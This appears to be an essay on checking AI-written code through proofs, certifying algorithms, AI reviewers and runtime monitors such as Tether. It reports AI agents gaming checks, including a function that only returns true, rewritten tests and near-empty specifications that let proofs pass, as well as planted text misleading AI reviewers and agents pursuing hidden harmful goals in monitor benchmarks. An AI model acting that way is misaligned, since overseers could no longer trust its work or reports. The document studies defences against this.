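The share of theorems proved rose from 13.82% to 100% in five months because Serbanuta and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, gave it worked examples, and let it revise each proof after seeing Lean's error messages. They develop the verifier they were testing, but the same model still solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs when they gave it those problems in the test's original format. For small programs with a good specification, finding the proof no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

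Larger programs are harder because their proofs depend on one another. The 43 projects in Ye and colleagues' test included ten that no agent solved. The agents had 90 minutes and used models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since improved on. But the original projects averaged only 2,899 lines, and the largest had 56,887, so we can infer little from the test about a program of a million lines.

### Checking each answer instead of the program

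Sha's sorting example needed no proof about the fast program because every list it produced was checked. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues describe a general version of this approach in *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer, and a much simpler program can check the certificate to confirm that the answer is correct.

Suppose the payments company wants to divide its shops between two account managers so that neither manager handles two competitors. The large program receives a list of competing pairs. If such a division exists, the program returns it, and the checker confirms that every shop has a manager and no competing pair shares one. If no division exists, the program returns an odd number of shops in a ring, each competing with the next. For example, shop A competes with B, B with C, and C with A. The managers would have to alternate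 around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of shops. To confirm this answer, the checker only has to find each pair of neighbors in the list and count the shops in the ring.

A SAT solver is a general-purpose program for puzzles like this one. It looks for a way to make a set of conditions true when each variable can only be true or false. Let A mean that the first manager gets shop A, and likewise for B and C. Each competing pair then gives two conditions: at least one of the two is true, and at most one is. To show that no solution exists, the solver can write a proof of two lines:

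1. *A is false.* The checker tries A as true. B and C must then both be false, but at least one of them has to be true.
2. *Contradiction.* With A false, B and C must both be true, but at most one of them may be.

The checker repeats this one kind of reasoning until the proof ends, and people don't have to trust the solver. But proofs can be enormous. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek solved a problem about Pythagorean triples with a proof of about 200 terabytes.

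For a payout, the certificate could be a list of the sales, refunds and fees that add up to the amount. The gatekeeper could compare each entry with the bank's records. But the payments service could leave a refund off the list and the entries would still add up to the payout, so the checker would also need a complete list of refunds.

### A compression library with a theorem

zlib is a compression library, written in C, that many computers and phones use to shrink files. De Moura describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite it in Lean with very little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version, ran it against zlib's existing tests and then proved theorems about it. When de Moura wrote, a faster version and the proof that it matched were still unfinished.

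The main theorem is:

decompress(compress(*data*, *level*)) = *data*, for every compression level and all data smaller than 1024³ bytes

In other words, compressing a file smaller than about 1.07 billion bytes and then decompressing it always gives back the original. De Moura attributes this limit to the way Claude built the proof, which used "fuel", a supply of steps that guarantees a program will eventually stop. The limit ensures there is enough fuel. The program may well work on larger files, but this theorem doesn't cover them.

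The theorem also doesn't require the library to compress anything, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It covers only what this compressor produces, so it gives no guarantee about damaged or malicious files from elsewhere.

Senjak (2018) had already proved a similar result for Deflate, the compression format that zlib uses, in another proof system. The 2026 result was new because a general-purpose AI system could do most of the work.

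### Bugs outside the proved part

In April 2026, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems from the Lean library and had a Claude agent attack the remaining code (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the library on more than 105 million inputs, many deliberately malformed. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found two faults in code the proofs didn't cover.

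One bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number it can hold, adding 24 wraps round to 23. The runtime would then reserve only 23 bytes but could read far more data into them, overwriting the memory beyond. When kirancodes wrote, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

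These results are encouraging for the proved code, but they provide less evidence about the theorem than they seem to. The attack mainly tested for memory errors and crashes, and Lean already prevents many memory errors, even without a theorem about compression. The C library has had many such errors. One function could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte area, according to zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*.

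Human experts' proofs have had the same weakness. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most came from false assumptions at the boundary between proved and unproved code, for example about how the network or disk behaves. They also looked for bugs in the proved protocols and found none.

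Supporters of proof can fairly reply that the bugs are in code the proofs don't cover. kirancodes recalls a similar result from 2011, when researchers tested the CompCert compiler and found bugs in its unproved front end but none in its proved optimisation steps. De Moura proposes extending the proofs layer by layer to file formats, storage, compilers and runtimes. Until that is done, a sandbox is an easy precaution. It could have stopped a crash or an overflow in the archive reader from affecting the rest of the computer. ARIA also says in its call for proposals that other routes of attack will remain and need defence in depth.

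### Proofs of the wrong thing

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should pick the shortest list from a collection. An AI-written specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list, but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could return [9] and still meet the specification.

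Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 such files from several AI models and methods. Only 42.3% of the files the verifier accepted passed three further checks on the specification. One check used examples of right and wrong results, and it alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. A failed check doesn't prove that a specification is wrong, and reviewers also found 36 probable defects in the reference specifications used for comparison.

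An AI system can also get a proof accepted by specifying almost nothing about what its program should do. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no specification of the result, so the proof covered only properties such as whether the program would finish. In the researchers' own system, every proof had to refer to a separate specification, but 11% to 15% of the proved programs still failed hidden tests.

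Even a sound specification can leave out something users need. Breen and colleagues took 127 programs proved correct for their easy and medium problems and ran them against the competition's original tests, where 89 exceeded the time or memory limit. The specifications required only correct answers, so the AI system could choose slow methods that were easier to prove. Translating the programs into Python slowed them further.

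De Moura suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification. The payments company's staff could write a program that recalculates each shop's balance from the full list of orders every time. An AI system would write the fast version and prove that both programs always give the same balances. Reviewers would then read ordinary code instead of logical formulas, though that code might still be long if there are many kinds of fees and refunds.

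He also argues that attempting a proof exposes wrong assumptions. Ye and colleagues found some support for this when they let agents prove that a requirement was impossible to meet, which uncovered several errors that human reviewers had missed. But this only works for requirements that contradict each other or the code, because forgetting a requirement makes the proof easier. Nora Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people audit them.

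### A new proof for every version

A proof covers only one version of a program, so Hu and colleagues prefer a fixed gatekeeper for drivers that AI systems keep rewriting. The usual reply is that the AI system can also write a new proof. If the specification hasn't changed, the checker can accept the new version without anyone reading the code or the proof.

Proving small programs correct has become cheap. Serbanuta and colleagues report a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes per proof, and a total of $1,792 for all 1,325 proofs. A second run, which tried a cheaper model first, cost about $643. At the median price, one proof for each of the 15,800 changes that Bun's automated account saved in one month would have cost about $19,000.

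However, a change to a large program may need many new proofs. Ye and colleagues found that agents that rewrote one part of a project sometimes broke proofs elsewhere. The most successful agent typically wrote about 1,077 lines of proof for 65 lines of code, or nearly 17 lines of proof per line of code. At that ratio, a million-line program would need about 17 million lines of proof. Nobody would have to read them, but the AI system would have to keep them all valid. Ye and colleagues leave testing this kind of maintenance to future work.

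If the AI system can't find a proof, the company doesn't know whether the new code is wrong or the proof is just hard to find. It can keep the old version running, or run the new one behind a gatekeeper.

The best place for the company to start may be proving the gatekeeper correct. Its dozen lines of rules are about the size of program that AI systems can already prove correct, and they seldom change. A proof could show, for example, that the day's transfers never exceed €500,000, even when requests arrive at the same time or the power fails, though it could not show that €500,000 is the right limit.

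## Using other AI systems to review and watch the code

Gatekeepers and proofs require people to write down what the large program must or must not do, but an AI reviewer can work without such a list. It can read a change to the payments service, infer from the surrounding code what the change is for, and report that it would send one shop's statement to another. If AI systems can do this as fast as other AI systems write code, the company might not need a small monitor that people can read.

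In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) argues that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Human attention doesn't grow that fast, but a company that runs more AI systems to write code can also run more to review it. Checking code may also be easier than writing it. In an article with the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reason that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a wrong one usually takes a few targeted guesses and tests.

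Trębacz wants review to be one of several layers, alongside sandboxes and monitors that check actions. Other developers rely on AI reviewers and large test suites for nearly everything.

### How Claude reviewed Claude's work on Bun

During the port of Bun from Zig to Rust, one copy of Claude wrote each change and at least two others reviewed it. Sumner kept the jobs apart because programmers who have written a change tend to want it accepted, and he says the same is true of Claude. The work went in a loop:

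1. The implementer writes the code. It has the Zig original, the porting plan and its own earlier reasoning.
2. Each reviewer gets the change but none of the implementer's reasoning. Its instructions are to assume that the code is wrong and find out how.
3. Another copy, the fixer, applies the reviewers' corrections before the change enters the shared code.

One fault the reviewers caught involved a pipe, a channel through which two programs exchange data. The new code called a C library to close the pipe, which the library does a moment later, but Rust would have automatically released the pipe's memory before then. The library would then have used memory that no longer belonged to the pipe, and released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, and the correction took one line. Sumner says the reviewers caught many such faults, but he gives no total and no estimate of how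 many they missed.

Bun's tests provided a separate check. They are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run against both the old program and the new one. On Linux, 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test passed on all six platforms.

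He says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade report from May 2026, critics objected that some tests had been changed to make the Rust version pass. Both claims could be true, since tests can be changed without being skipped or deleted.

### Faults that got past the reviewers

Sumner explains three of the 19 known regressions besides the missing hot-reload step. Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, whereas the old version ignored the last byte. A placeholder left in the port cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Bun also misprinted the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

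Sumner says most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The placeholder should have been easier to catch, because a comment beside it described it as a temporary stand-in. A monitor wouldn't have helped with the crashes, the low limit or the misspelled name, because none of them would have broken a rule about forbidden actions.

After the merge, Bun went through 11 rounds of AI security review. The team also set up a program that continuously feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

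Outside opinion is divided. Prisma, a software company whose hosting service runs on Bun, chose the Rust version because it passed Prisma's tests, which the earlier version had failed. Techzine reports complaints from users about faults that the Zig version did not have. Piirainen counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision in August, compared with 441 for React, a widely used web library. He also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposals now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Some of the 5,000 may be duplicates or abandoned, but a queue that long suggests that AI review had not removed the bottleneck.

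It is hard to tell which later problems the port caused. A Japanese migration log, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), lists four things that broke in the move to version 1.4. It also refers to Bun's official list of incompatible changes, so the team may have intended some or all of the breakages. Version 1.4.3 fixed 166 issues in October (Sumner, *Bun v1.4.3*, 2026), but that number doesn't show how many faults the port introduced.

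### OpenAI's test of its own reviewer

OpenAI trained a dedicated code reviewer as part of Codex. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, as well as every change to OpenAI's own code. It works better when it can read the whole codebase and run programs. Giving it only the change produced more false alarms.

That finding is compatible with Sumner's main aim, which was to keep the author's reasoning from the reviewer. A reviewer could read all the surrounding code without seeing the author's arguments for the change.

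Trębacz and colleagues tested how much computation an AI reviewer needs to find serious faults in code. They collected faults in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then gave a newer reviewer different limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the newer reviewer found "a large share" of the known serious faults. Raising the limit mostly reduced false alarms.

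The reviewer consistently found more of the known faults in code written by people than in code written by Codex. Its performance also fell more sharply on Codex's code when the budget shrank. This weakens the case for low-budget AI review, because the reviewers are meant to handle AI-written code.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test includes only faults somebody has already identified, so it can't show how many faults every reviewer has missed. If the newer reviewer reports a fault that isn't in the test, a person has to work out whether it is right. They also have no direct way to tell whether Codex is learning to write code that its own reviewer won't question. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so author and reviewer may share blind spots.

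Trębacz and colleagues rely on indirect signs of the reviewer's effectiveness. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote alone, and 46% of those comments lead to code changes, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. They conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But these percentages only describe the comments it makes, and the greater danger is the faults it doesn't comment on.

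OpenAI deliberately accepts some missed faults because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer should comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, a fault would cost €2,000, a person's check costs €30, and a false alarm costs another €50 in wasted effort and lost trust. If the AI reviewer estimates a 10% chance of a fault, the expected gain from commenting is 200 − 30 − 45 = €125, so it should comment. At 2%, the expected gain is 40 − 30 − 49 = −€39, so it should stay silent. This rule is sensible for ordinary bugs, but someone who deliberately hides a fault will try to make it look unlikely.

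### What happened to review when one company doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI.

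| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of changes tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. Late in the period, the company began letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

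Code quality didn't visibly decline. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that AI systems can take over much of the checking. Over the same period the codebase grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million, far more than anyone could reread.

He and his colleagues caution that the finding has limits. Counting reversals and quick fixes misses outages, faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that has become hard to maintain. The company may also have given AI systems the safer jobs. Other companies may see smaller gains, because this one was unusually well placed to benefit and had no limits on its spending on AI tools. And a rare, very damaging failure might well not occur in ten months.

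Human review has also declined elsewhere, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% if only continuously active projects are counted.

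In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project reviewed almost everything it merged. Projects that did skip reviews merged 69% of AI agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes.

### Code that no person writes or reads

StrongDM sells software that controls who may log in to a company's systems. In July 2025 it formed a three-person team with rules against people writing or reviewing code. Willison (2026), an independent developer who saw a demonstration, confirms that nobody on the team looks at the code. McCarthy (2026) describes how the team works in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* and suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. By comparison, at the company He and colleagues studied, spending on the main coding tool had reached $856 per developer a month.

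Ordinary tests soon proved inadequate. The AI agents found that they could pass a narrowly written test with a function consisting only of "return true". They could also rewrite any test stored with the code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe from start to finish what a user wants to do, and often kept them outside the codebase. An AI judge estimates what fraction of the runs through these scenarios would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs.

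Keeping the scenarios separate from the code follows the same reasoning as Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. But the score is an average. If the payments company simulated 10,000 payouts and the judge accepted 99.9% of them, ten might still be wrong, and the score would be the same whether each was wrong by €5 or €500,000. McCarthy reports no fault rates or losses from the software in use, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how safe the results are.

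The Stanford Law School commentary *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses who is liable if such software fails because of an error that no person ever saw. It could be the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product. Existing law rests on the assumption that somebody looked at the work. A customer who asks how the software was made could get a truthful answer and still have no standard for judging it. Contracts still include the "as is" disclaimers that vendors wrote for software that people had reviewed.

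The commentary says that AI-written code may be better than human code. Its main concern is that when the code fails, nobody will know why or how to repair it. A small monitor wouldn't settle who is liable for the rest of the program, but it would at least let the payments company name the employees who read the transfer rules and approved the €10,000 limit.

### Combining an AI reviewer with fixed rules

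An AI reviewer can catch mistakes that nobody thought to forbid. The four rules allow a €9,000 payout to an approved shop, but a reviewer might notice that the code converts euros to cents twice. An AI system could also watch the payments service while it runs. If it read each outgoing email, it could stop one shop's statement from going to another shop.

An AI reviewer's verdicts are less predictable than those of the €10,000 rule, which always gives the same answer for the same input. OpenAI's reviewer reports far more possible faults when told to share everything than when told to report only certain breakages. When the supplier replaces the model, the company gets a reviewer with different weaknesses that nobody has had time to discover.

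The text that an AI reviewer reads can also mislead it. When Claude began adding long comments to excuse its workarounds in Bun, Sumner had to tell the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. A comment might also falsely claim that the security team had approved an exception. In experiments by Felendler and colleagues, planted text led an AI system to create an administrator. The gatekeeper checks only the payee, the amount and the order number, so a persuasive explanation has no effect on it.

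People can read the gatekeeper's rules and work out what it will do with any transfer. They can't do this with a large neural network, so they have to judge an AI reviewer by its record. Even a single verdict can be hard to assess. Trębacz recalls several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade its comments also found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain. Trębacz has already seen people start to treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe to release.

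The payments company could get some of the benefits of both by letting the AI reviewer hold back transfers that the four rules allow, but not release any that they forbid. If planted text persuaded the reviewer to approve a fraudulent transfer, the rules would still limit the company's loss to €10,000 on that transfer and €500,000 that day. If the reviewer held back good transfers, the shops would have to wait for an employee to check each one.

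## The objection that the gravest dangers escape any short set of rules

The €10,000 limit works because the company knew in advance that a very large transfer would be dangerous. Sceptics object that serious accidents mostly come from dangers the designers overlooked or misunderstood, so the monitor's rule will be missing or wrong. There is also a mathematical objection that a monitor cannot enforce some requirements, even when people can state them exactly.

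### Accidents in which every part works as specified

After nearly 40 years in safety engineering, Leveson writes in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She has looked at hundreds of these accidents and says that none happened because programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe.

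Software causes physical harm through the equipment it controls, so the harm depends on that equipment and its surroundings. A person or program controlling a machine relies on a model of its current state, and Leveson says that unsafe commands most often come from a wrong model. For example, flight software that wrongly detects a stall may issue the correct command for escaping one and endanger an aircraft that was flying normally.

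Accidents can also come from the way parts interact. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson says software allows unprecedented complexity and coupling. Suppose the payments service sends the largest payouts first, as its specification requires. If the Christmas rush pushes total payouts above the gatekeeper's daily ceiling, the smallest shops go unpaid day after day, even though neither program has a bug.

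The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, ended in such an accident. Its engineers had reused the system that measured the rocket's movements in the older Ariane 4. One part of the system's software had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because Ariane 4 had needed it. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a number grew too large for the 16 bits allotted to it. The measuring unit was designed to shut down after any such error, so it did. The main computer then read the unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up. Leveson points out that the same software had been safe in Ariane 4.

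A human-written monitor based on the same specification would not have flagged the unit's shutdown, because the shutdown followed a protective rule based on the assumption that an impossible number meant broken hardware. A rule about the hazard, such as a limit on the angle between the rocket and its direction of flight, would have been better. But the monitor would have needed its own instruments to measure that angle and another way to steer the rocket to save it.

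Leveson's argument applies to proofs as well as monitors. She says formal verification can only show that two formal models agree, and that no complete mathematical model of a complex physical system exists.

Leveson's count of accidents is less decisive than it sounds. When other people blame a program's logic, she always traces the flaw to inadequate requirements. If almost any coding error can count as a missing requirement, the count is little evidence of how often coding errors cause harm. In 1993 she and Turner had treated the Therac-25 as an exception to the usual pattern. Many of the industries she studies also check their code heavily before using it, which leaves fewer coding errors to cause accidents, so a million lines of code that nobody has read may fail differently.

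A rule about an outcome can also guard against causes that nobody foresaw. The Therac-20's circuits blocked the beam even though their designers didn't know about the editing bug. Leveson recommends identifying the hazards of the whole system and tracing them to the behaviour of its parts, which is also a good way to find rules for a monitor. Her objection therefore applies most strongly to rules derived from the large program's specification.

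### What a monitor can enforce from a single run

Even a perfectly understood requirement may be unenforceable. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analyzed what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program step by step and stops it just before a breach. Such a monitor has information only about what the program has done so far in that run, not about what the program will do next or would have done with different inputs.

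Let *σ* be a run, meaning a finite or endless sequence of steps, and let *ok*(*σ*) be the monitor's test of that run. Schneider shows that the requirement has to meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run by itself. The program meets the requirement exactly when *ok*(*σ*) is true for every run *σ* it can produce.
- A breach is permanent. If *ok* is false for an unfinished run, it is false for every continuation of that run. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a breach pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
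- A breach shows after a finite number of steps. If *ok*(*σ*) is false, there is a number *i* such that *ok* is already false for the first *i* steps of *σ*.

A requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen and any breach shows at a definite moment. The payments monitor's four rules are safety properties. For example, a transfer of €12,000 breaks the limit when it goes out, and no later transfer can undo the breach.

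"Every shop eventually gets paid" cannot meet both the second and third conditions. If the monitor treats an unpaid shop as a breach, a payment tomorrow would repair the breach, which violates the second. If it doesn't, a shop could wait forever without the monitor ever detecting a breach, which violates the third. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except provide the service, but the program can still do nothing.

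Adding a deadline helps only partly. "Every shop gets paid within three days" is a safety property, because a breach can be detected when the third day ends. But the monitor can't prevent the breach, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

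Some limits on information fail the first condition. Suppose the payments service sets each shop's fee, and the bookshop's fee this month is 1.9%. If the fee would have been 1.9% whatever a rival shop had sold, it reveals nothing about the rival's sales. If it would have been 2.1% had the rival sold less, the bookshop can learn something about those sales from its own bill. The monitor receives the same 1.9% in both cases. To tell them apart, it would also need the fee the service would have charged in a run that never took place.

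A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it refuses every message in the second state. This prevents the program from sending out what it read, but also blocks every harmless message after the read. For the shops' fees, the company could forbid the code that sets one shop's fee from reading any other shop's sales, but it would then have to give up legitimate discounts based on comparisons between shops.

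The rule about messages also depends on what counts as sending one. Schneider warns that a large program may contain many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and the monitor's definition has to include them all. A one-line rule may therefore require a detailed study of the program.

### Holding actions back until they are complete

Schneider's monitor can only let a step through or stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own, which they model as "edit automata". Whatever such a monitor lets out must obey the rule, and if a run already obeys the rule, the monitor must not change that run's meaning.

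Suppose every transfer needs a matching entry in the company's accounts. A transfer without an entry breaks the rule, but the entry repairs the breach a moment later, so the rule isn't a safety property. An edit automaton can still enforce it:

1. The payments service requests a transfer. The monitor holds it back and reports to the service that the transfer has gone through.
2. The service writes the matching entry.
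3. The monitor now has a complete pair and releases both.

If the entry never arrives, the monitor never releases the transfer. Databases use the same method to make sure a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any "infinite renewal property", provided that a computer can decide whether each finite run obeys the rule and that doing nothing is allowed. For every endless run *σ*, such a property satisfies

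*ok*(*σ*) is true ⇔ *ok* is true for the first *i* steps of *σ*, for infinitely many values of *i*

In the accounting example, a good run reaches an acceptable point after every completed pair, and at each of these points the monitor can release the actions it has been holding. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some requirements of progress, such as the requirement that a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor can't make the program carry out an audit, but it can hold back all the program's other actions until the program does so.

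Holding actions back doesn't work when tasks overlap. Suppose every order a service accepts must eventually lead to a payout, and the service always accepts the next order before it pays out the last one. Every order leads to a payout, so the run as a whole obeys the rule. But one order is always outstanding, so the monitor never reaches a point where the rule holds and never releases anything. Ligatti and colleagues give this example in terms of opening and closing resources, and show that edit automata can enforce the rule only if there is a single resource.

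Some actions can't be delayed. If a program emails a supplier and needs the reply before it can continue, the monitor has to let the email through and can't take it back afterwards. An edit automaton can do more than Schneider's monitor, but it still observes only one run, so it can't check the bookshop's fee.

### Tether, a monitor that lets commands run before it decides

Tether is a recent monitor that holds back a program's effects until it has checked them. It comes from a team at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built it for AI agents that write software by typing commands into a computer. A single command can start a program of any size, and its text may not show what that program will do. Tether therefore runs the command first, in a way that lets it discard the results:

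1. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the real files. It can read those files, but its changes go into the layer. A local relay holds any message that the command tries to send over the network.
2. Tether records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
3. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the rules.
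4. If the rules allow every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the messages. Otherwise it throws them away.

The monitor tracks where data came from. Every file has one label for its confidentiality (public, internal, sensitive or secret) and another for whether its source is trusted. A file that combines several others gets the strictest of their labels. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to upload a public report to an outside website. When the agent later copies a sensitive list of the company's servers into the report, the report's label becomes "sensitive", and Tether blocks the upload command it allowed before. This is more precise than Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file, because the agent can still upload reports that contain nothing sensitive.

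System calls don't show exactly what a program did with the data it read. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the contents of the first may have gone into the second. This assumption keeps Tether from missing a leak, but can make it block a harmless program.

The team's policy has 24 rules, along with lists of protected files and permitted network addresses. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that it guarantees seven broader requirements for runs of any length. One is that if the agent's working memory contains no secret data at the start, none ever reaches it.

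The proofs assume that Tether has translated the system calls correctly, but the translator has not been proved correct. The team tested it with randomly generated sequences of file operations. They also had an AI agent try to get past Tether in ten tasks in a simulated environment. The share of successful attacks fell from 40% to 0% over three versions. The test was small and used one attacking model, but each successful attack revealed a particular fault, which the team fixed. The trusted base also includes the host computer's entire operating system kernel, so it is far larger than the rules.

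### How Tether compared with an AI monitor

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of tests for AI agents. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration on 88 Linux setups, and LinuxArena covers software work in ten simulated production environments. The agent did only its assigned task in some runs and also pursued a harmful goal in others.

The team compared Tether with Auto Mode, the AI monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5. They tested Auto Mode with its standard instructions and again with Tether's rules and lists added.

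| Monitor | Tests | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| Tether | LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| AI monitor, standard | MonitoringBenchHonest | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| AI monitor, standard | LinuxArena | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| AI monitor with the rules | MonitoringBenchHonest | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
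| AI monitor with the rules | LinuxArena | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Overall, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and raised false alarms in 4.7% of harmless runs. The standard AI monitor caught 91.6% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 9.7% of harmless runs. When it was given the rules, those figures fell to 89.2% and 3.5%. It applied the rules inconsistently, allowing some connections to addresses that weren't on the permitted list, and it could give different verdicts on the same run.

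The AI monitor performed poorly mainly on MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, the AI monitor with the rules missed only two of 145 attacks and raised a third as many false alarms as Tether. A company that expected work like LinuxArena's might reasonably prefer the AI monitor, unless it considered two missed attacks too many.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 flagged changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven flagged connections to outside addresses it hadn't listed. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to flag these, and say a later version could ask the user instead of refusing. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the computer, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. The researchers regard this as a basic limitation of monitoring system calls. They also warn that real attacks are rare, so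 most of what Tether blocks in everyday use will be harmless.

The perfect score doesn't show how well the same rules would do on unfamiliar work, because an AI system helped draft the policy and the team refined it by running it on traces from the benchmarks. However, the team set each task's permissions from the description of the assigned task, without using information about the harmful goal.

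### The runs outside the comparison

The 344 attacks are only those within Tether's scope. The team left out runs they couldn't replay. They also left out runs where the agent started background processes or used databases, because Tether can't yet follow data through either. A further group of runs caused harm without breaking any rule about files, networks or privileges.

Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena require an understanding of content, which no formal monitor can provide. It is unclear from the paper whether these percentages are of all runs or only of those outside the main comparison. Either way, this is a large gap in what the rules can cover, and better tracking of system calls won't close it.

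For example, an agent assigned to correct the fee calculation has to change the file that contains it. Tether can check that the agent changed only that file and put no secret data in it. It can't check whether the new calculation is right, so someone who knows what the company charges has to read the change.

The comparison excludes the runs in which an AI monitor's ability to read would matter most, which favours Tether. The results don't show how many of the attacks in those runs the AI monitor would have caught. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding trusted AI classifiers to Tether for such cases, but any guarantee would then depend on the classifiers being right.

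Tether can at least detect when an agent is using background processes or databases, and then refuse or ask the user. The team says this would let it cover another 36.3% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% of those in LinuxArena. But a monitor that blocks all database use would be little help to a payments company, whose main program needs its database for every order.

### A plausible payment to the wrong shop

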